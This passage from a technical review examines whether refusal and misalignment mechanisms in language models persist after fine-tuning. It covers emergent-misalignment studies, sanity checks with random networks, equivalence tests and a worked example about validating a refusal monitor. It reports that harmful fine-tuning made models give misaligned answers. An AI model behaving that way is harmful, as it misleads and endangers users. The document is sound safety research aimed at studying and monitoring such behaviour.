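The answers didn't become less coherent. The finance and sports results are strong, but the medical result is less certain. In that case, replacing the top heads reduced misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 20.2. Each figure in the first two rows comes from 144 answers to nine prompts, so other prompts could give quite different results. The heads may only pass on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers.

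Finally, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the three shared heads' outputs between siblings and calculated the recovery ratio, with the parent's outputs as the zero point. Recovery ranged from 0.59 (medical outputs in the finance model) to 1.19 (sports outputs in the medical model). The interval for the lowest ratio was 0.42 to 0.81, so those outputs were not fully interchangeable. The intervals for the other five transplants included 1.

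These ratios describe a fairly small effect on the models' preference between fixed responses. Replacing the three heads with the parent's lowered the average log-probability advantage of misaligned responses by 0.06 to 0.12 nats per token. Fine-tuning had raised this advantage by about 0.29 on a separate set of ten prompts, so the heads account for perhaps 20–40% of the change. Nadaf's results show that harmless training can shift this kind of preference.

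As a control, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a model on good medical advice. Replacing the medical sibling's top five heads in this model changed its preference by only 0.004, which makes a general training effect less likely. Using the good-advice model as a donor would be a useful further control.

### Common ancestry as a confounder

Models fine-tuned from the same parent can have similar mechanisms because they inherited them. Suppose the parent has a few heads that strongly affect how cautious its answers are. Any fine-tuning that makes the answers less cautious will probably change what those heads do, so finding changes in the same heads in three of these models is closer to one observation than to three independent ones.

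Whether a shared parent model is a problem depends on the claim. If a researcher asks whether a model inherited its parent's mechanism, common ancestry is part of the answer. But the claim that harmful training generally leads to one mechanism needs evidence from models with different parents. The studies by Nadaf and by Haseeb and Tahir each used models trained from a single parent.

Haseeb and Tahir's sibling models also shared the same training recipe and random seed. They used LoRA adapters, which add a product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. Usually A starts with random values and B with zeros, so early training mainly changes B, and the adapter responds only to the directions that A selects. If the seed also set A, the adapters in all three models initially responded to the same random directions. Repeating the training with different seeds would show how much this matters.

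Haseeb and Tahir also used the same response pairs to measure all three siblings, and the medical model wrote both responses in every pair. Any peculiarities in these texts could bias all three directions the same way and make the head rankings more alike. Response pairs from each sibling, or from an unrelated model, would avoid this.

### Siblings whose directions do not match

However, models trained from the same parent don't necessarily have similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models that shared a parent, either Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Some of the Qwen models learned unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers also rewrote some datasets as programming tasks without changing their content.

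| Parent | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

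The format of the training data seems to affect the direction more than its subject does. Training on bad medical advice and on bad taste in music gave similar directions when both were in chat format, but the same medical advice written as code gave a less similar direction.

Ablation also failed to transfer between models. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the sibling model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

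Part of the difference in cosines could be noise. Changing the format of the datasets reduced the misalignment they caused by about half on average, and a weaker effect makes the estimated direction less precise. Measuring the repeat level for each sibling would show how much this lowers the cosines. Noise is a less obvious explanation for the rise to 15.28%, but ablating random directions would show how unusual it is.

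The sibling models behind Nadaf's 0.90 result and Haseeb and Tahir's shared heads were all fine-tuned on advice, so neither result shows that models trained on different formats converge. Nadaf also found that the parent model's persona subspaces for code and advice overlap, but a parent can represent reckless programmers and reckless doctors similarly even if fine-tuning on code changes something else.

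Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. Their fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data, as measured in the parent model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 fine-tunes. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no consistent relation. Fine-tuning therefore affects a model differently from telling it to be evil, but a shared persona mechanism could still exist if prompts like the training data activate it more strongly.

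Evidence from sparse autoencoders suggests that several mechanisms are involved. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models from three families. They compared versions of each model fine-tuned on harmful advice with versions fine-tuned on good advice in the same domain, so that changes due to the domain itself would cancel out. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity.

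Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the other three models, random features from the same list of strengthened features almost never caused misalignment. But only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected by meaning caused it, and the three strongest of these in Gemma 2 9B had different effects. One produced fantasies of being worshipped, another produced moral rules about gender, and the third produced calls for collective mobilisation.

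The features most effective at causing misalignment were not always the most effective at reversing it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2, suppressing the feature that was most effective at causing misalignment failed to restore good behaviour across training domains, although suppressing a different feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches the mechanism that fine-tuning strengthened.

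The effects of superficial differences between datasets can also be mistaken for lasting changes in a model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model seemed immune to the second round of bad advice, but the good answers had been much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared. Sudden turns in the adapter's weights also did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour, so the geometry of an update is not enough to show that misalignment has appeared.

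### Which kinds of sameness the results support

The answer depends on the view of sameness and on whether the comparison is between parent and child or between siblings.

| View | Parent and misaligned child | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Little direct evidence | Satisfied for advice data, but not between advice and insecure code |
| Same up to a fitted map | Little direct evidence, since the 0.513 compares domains within the parent | Satisfied for advice data without a map; a map might still align advice with code |
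| Same learned feature | Partly satisfied: features from a fixed dictionary become more active | Partly satisfied: some features work across domains and others don't |
| Same components | The heads exist in both, but the child's outputs contribute more to misalignment | Partly satisfied: three of the top five heads are the same |
| Same causal role | Partly satisfied: removing the parent's subspace eliminates 36% of the misalignment | Largely satisfied for the three heads in advice models, but ablating the insecure-code direction had the opposite effect |

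## The sceptical view, and a test sequence that answers it

All the tests so far start with a method that finds a mechanism in one checkpoint. If that method returns a plausible mechanism for almost any network, it will return one for both the parent and the child. A sceptic can therefore argue that the two mechanisms sometimes match only because the researcher used the same method and prompts on both checkpoints.

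### Mechanisms in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

The AI version of the experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some dimensions of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe is a harder problem because it really can predict sentiment. Random layers preserve much of the information about which words are in a sentence, and words such as "terrible" predict its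 sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The p-value uses the formula from Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test, with random copies in place of shuffled scores, so twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05. With 100 copies, sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on the random copies at any layer. But trained networks can pass this test. In Pythia-160M, a probe for the locations of places explained about 45% of the variance from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

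Information that comes from the words themselves can look like a mechanism that survives every update. This is probably what happened when Maruyama and Pace took a harmfulness direction from an untrained model and found that it worked on much later checkpoints.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model describe the features. In many settings, the descriptions were about as good at predicting where a feature would be active in the random models as in the trained ones. However, in later layers, features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few.

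Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept parts of the SAE close to random values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). In one variant, each decoder vector could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, so the features were still partly learned. But Korznikov and colleagues also observed that the decoder vectors of ordinary SAEs stay near their starting points. SAEs trained on two checkpoints could therefore match only because they started from the same random weights.

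Causal methods can also mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that swapping activations through a flexible non-linear map gave the predicted answer more than 80% of the time in networks with random weights.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even in a trained network, the evidence may fit several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both matched the network perfectly, and together the two could be mapped onto it in 159 ways.

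When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number. It is therefore hard to predict the number for language models, which are far larger but also perform far more tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A explains every output, and so does one with only B. The two circuits are equally simple, so a preference for simpler circuits can't decide between them. If a search returns A in the parent and B in the child, the researcher may report a new mechanism although nothing has changed.

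Another intervention resolves this case. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares it but still calls for null models and error bars. A company with a refusal monitor can accept several valid circuits, as long as the one it uses has the same effect in both checkpoints. An auditor who claims the child checkpoint refuses because of one particular circuit needs stronger evidence.

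Another reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for other kinds. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

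A positive control makes this result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The method used on the Pythia models detected this difference. It could still miss small effects in the Pythia models, since accuracy had to differ by at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

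He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, offer the most constructive reply. They call a claim certifiable if experiments can distinguish the model from every model for which the claim is false. Certifying it then takes at least

ln(1/α) / D

interventions on average. Here α is the accepted error rate, and D is the information per intervention that separates the model from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If α is 0.05 and D is 0.01, the minimum is about 300. He and colleagues registered claims such as "at most three heads suffice for this task" in advance, along with their predicted costs. They certified 220 of 223.

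Beating a null model does not establish what a mechanism does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether SAE features were active mainly on one concept. The test rejected all 16 meaningless features, but ablation confirmed a specific effect on that concept for only 45% of the real features that passed, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. A test of persistence therefore needs both null models and interventions.

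### Fixing the claim in advance

The researcher first writes down the behaviour, the layer and token position, the prompts, the measure, and the largest change that would not matter. As McCann notes, a claim that misses a threshold fixed in advance has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

The claim must also specify the parent's mechanism. He et al. certified in five models that removing some direction stops refusals of more than 90% of harmful requests, using 120 to 200 prompts per model. Certifying this for both parent and child would not show persistence, because the direction could be different in each. The child must therefore be tested with the parent's direction as the only candidate.

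Measures that depend on a threshold are a poor choice because a tiny change near it can look like a new mechanism. In one language model that He and colleagues followed through training, the smallest circuit to pass a 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back again while accuracy stayed the same.

Shan (2026) gives an example of such a plan in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*. Shan tested whether activation differences between operations such as "next" and "previous" would carry over from one set of symbols to another, such as from numbers to letters. Shan fixed 36 candidates and the controls in advance, chose the layers on one dataset, and used the same layers on a second. Only one candidate passed on both datasets.

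### Chance, repeats and unrelated updates

The next step is to measure the chance level using directions for unrelated concepts, and the repeat level using separate sets of prompts in each checkpoint. Repeating the whole extraction with shuffled labels provides another useful null. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a direction in Llama-3.2-3B clearly beat a control that matched only the covariance of the activations, but a direction extracted from shuffled labels reproduced most of its effect.

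Randomised networks are too weak a control for the comparison between parent and child, because they lack everything the two models share. The researcher should also compare the update with unrelated updates of equal size:

1. Fine-tune at least 19 copies of the parent on harmless data, using the same training method as the real update but different data and seeds.
2. Adjust the learning rate or the number of steps until the total weight change is about the same as in the real update.
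3. Check whether each copy still refuses harmful requests, since harmless training can also weaken refusal.
4. Run the whole analysis on every copy, including any search over layers.
5. Count the copies whose similarity to the parent is as low as the child's or lower, add one, and divide by the number of copies plus one.

With 19 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. A low p-value means the update changed the mechanism more than ordinary training does. The mechanism may not have persisted even if the p-value is high, because ordinary training may have changed it too.

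The analysis also needs a case where the mechanism is known to be lost. For example, the researcher can remove the refusal direction from the weights of a copy of the parent. If the test still indicates persistence in that copy, it can't detect the change that matters most. Training 19 copies is practical for small adapters but not for a full round of post-training. With only five copies, the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

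### A held-out map and a two-way transplant

If the direction has moved, the researcher fits a linear map between the checkpoints on ordinary text and tests it on held-out prompts. A similarity score such as CKA can't confirm the map, because it doesn't use the map. When *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* randomly rotated its fitted maps, CKA stayed the same although the maps no longer worked. A rule that accepted a map if either CKA or the map's fit was high let through 12 of 20 false maps between Pythia activations. A test of whether a change in one set of activations had the matching effect in the other rejected all 20 and accepted all four real maps.

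The researcher then transplants the mechanism from parent to child and from child to parent, with the controls described earlier.

Trying several layers, directions or prompt sets makes a false positive more likely, so the p-values need a correction. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of candidates, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. Shan corrected for all 36 candidates, although only six did the task well enough to test in the second data set, and the successful one had a corrected p-value of 0.007. If a claim requires every test to succeed, as with transplants in both directions, no correction is necessary because each additional test makes the claim harder to support.

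### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference may only reflect noisy data, so an equivalence test starts by assuming that there is an important difference. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is at or below a lower margin and one of the hypothesis that it is at or above an upper margin. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can claim equivalence. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between the margins. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

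Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases the margins on the smallest effect that would matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of drug regulators, who accept two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measured levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Some researchers instead report the narrowest margin that their data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that such a margin only shows which effects the data rule out. It doesn't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that smaller effects were unimportant.

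Equivalence tests often need many prompts. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same items:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √q / m)²

Here q is the share of items on which one model succeeds and the other fails, and m is the margin. If the models are equal on average, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of success, but the chance that both succeed is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% requires replacing 0.842 in the formula with 1.282. The scores of two compressed versions of one Qwen model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 maths problems, but 17.7% of the individual results differed. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems, but an 80% chance of passing both tests takes about 3,780. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had a margin stated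 in advance.

The same formula, with 1.282, works for refusal rates. If a transplant changes the decision on 20% of prompts and the margin is five percentage points, the test needs about 685 prompts.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and wants to know whether its refusal mechanism persists. The company decides in advance that recovery after a transplant must lie between 0.80 and 1.25 in both directions. In the earlier refusal example, a recovery of 0.80 meant the model refused 74% of harmful prompts instead of 90%. A company that couldn't accept that drop would need a stricter margin.

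Within each checkpoint, refusal directions from separate sets of prompts have a cosine of 0.89. Between parent and child, the cosine is 0.62. Directions for unrelated concepts have cosines below 0.15, while the refusal directions of 19 harmless fine-tunes of equal size have cosines of 0.81 to 0.88 with the parent's. The child's direction is therefore related to the parent's but has moved further than in any of the controls. Correcting for noise gives a cosine of 0.62/0.89, or 0.70, which is an angle of about 46 degrees.

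A map fitted on ordinary text raises the cosine to 0.86 on held-out prompts, while a map fitted on shuffled pairs leaves it near zero. After the same correction, an angle of about 15 degrees remains. Most of the movement was therefore a change of coordinates that also affected ordinary text.

The company then ablates the child's direction and uses the map to insert the parent's direction in its place. Recovery is 0.91, with a 90% interval of 0.78 to 1.04. Random and wrong-concept vectors recover less than 0.15, and the child's own direction, measured again, recovers almost everything. The child-to-parent transplant passes both margins, so the verdict depends on the parent-to-child transplant.

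The interval is well below the upper margin but extends just below the lower one. Its half-width of 0.13 implies a standard error of 0.079, so 0.91 is 1.39 standard errors above 0.80 and the one-sided p-value is 0.08. The direction moved and its function probably survived, but the company has not shown equivalence. It should neither keep the old monitor without the map nor certify that refusal works as before.

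Lowering the margin to 0.75 now would defeat its purpose. If the true recovery is 0.91, a new test would need about 3.2 times as many prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. Adding prompts until the test passes would raise the error rate, unless the company had planned to use a method that allows stopping at any time, such as He and colleagues' certificates.

### What each result allows

In the table, "geometry matches" means that the direction agrees with the parent's without a fitted map, within a margin set from the repeat level. "Transplant works" means that the 90% interval lies inside the margins for transplants in both directions, and "transplant fails" means that it lies entirely below the lower margin in at least one direction. The worked example belongs in the second row, but its transplant result is still undecided.

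| | Transplant works | Transplant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry matches | The mechanism persists, within the stated margins and on the kinds of prompts tested | The direction persists, but the model no longer uses it in the same way |
| Geometry doesn't match | The function persists in a different form, and tools built for the parent need a map or retraining | There is no evidence that the mechanism persists, but calling it replaced requires finding the new one |
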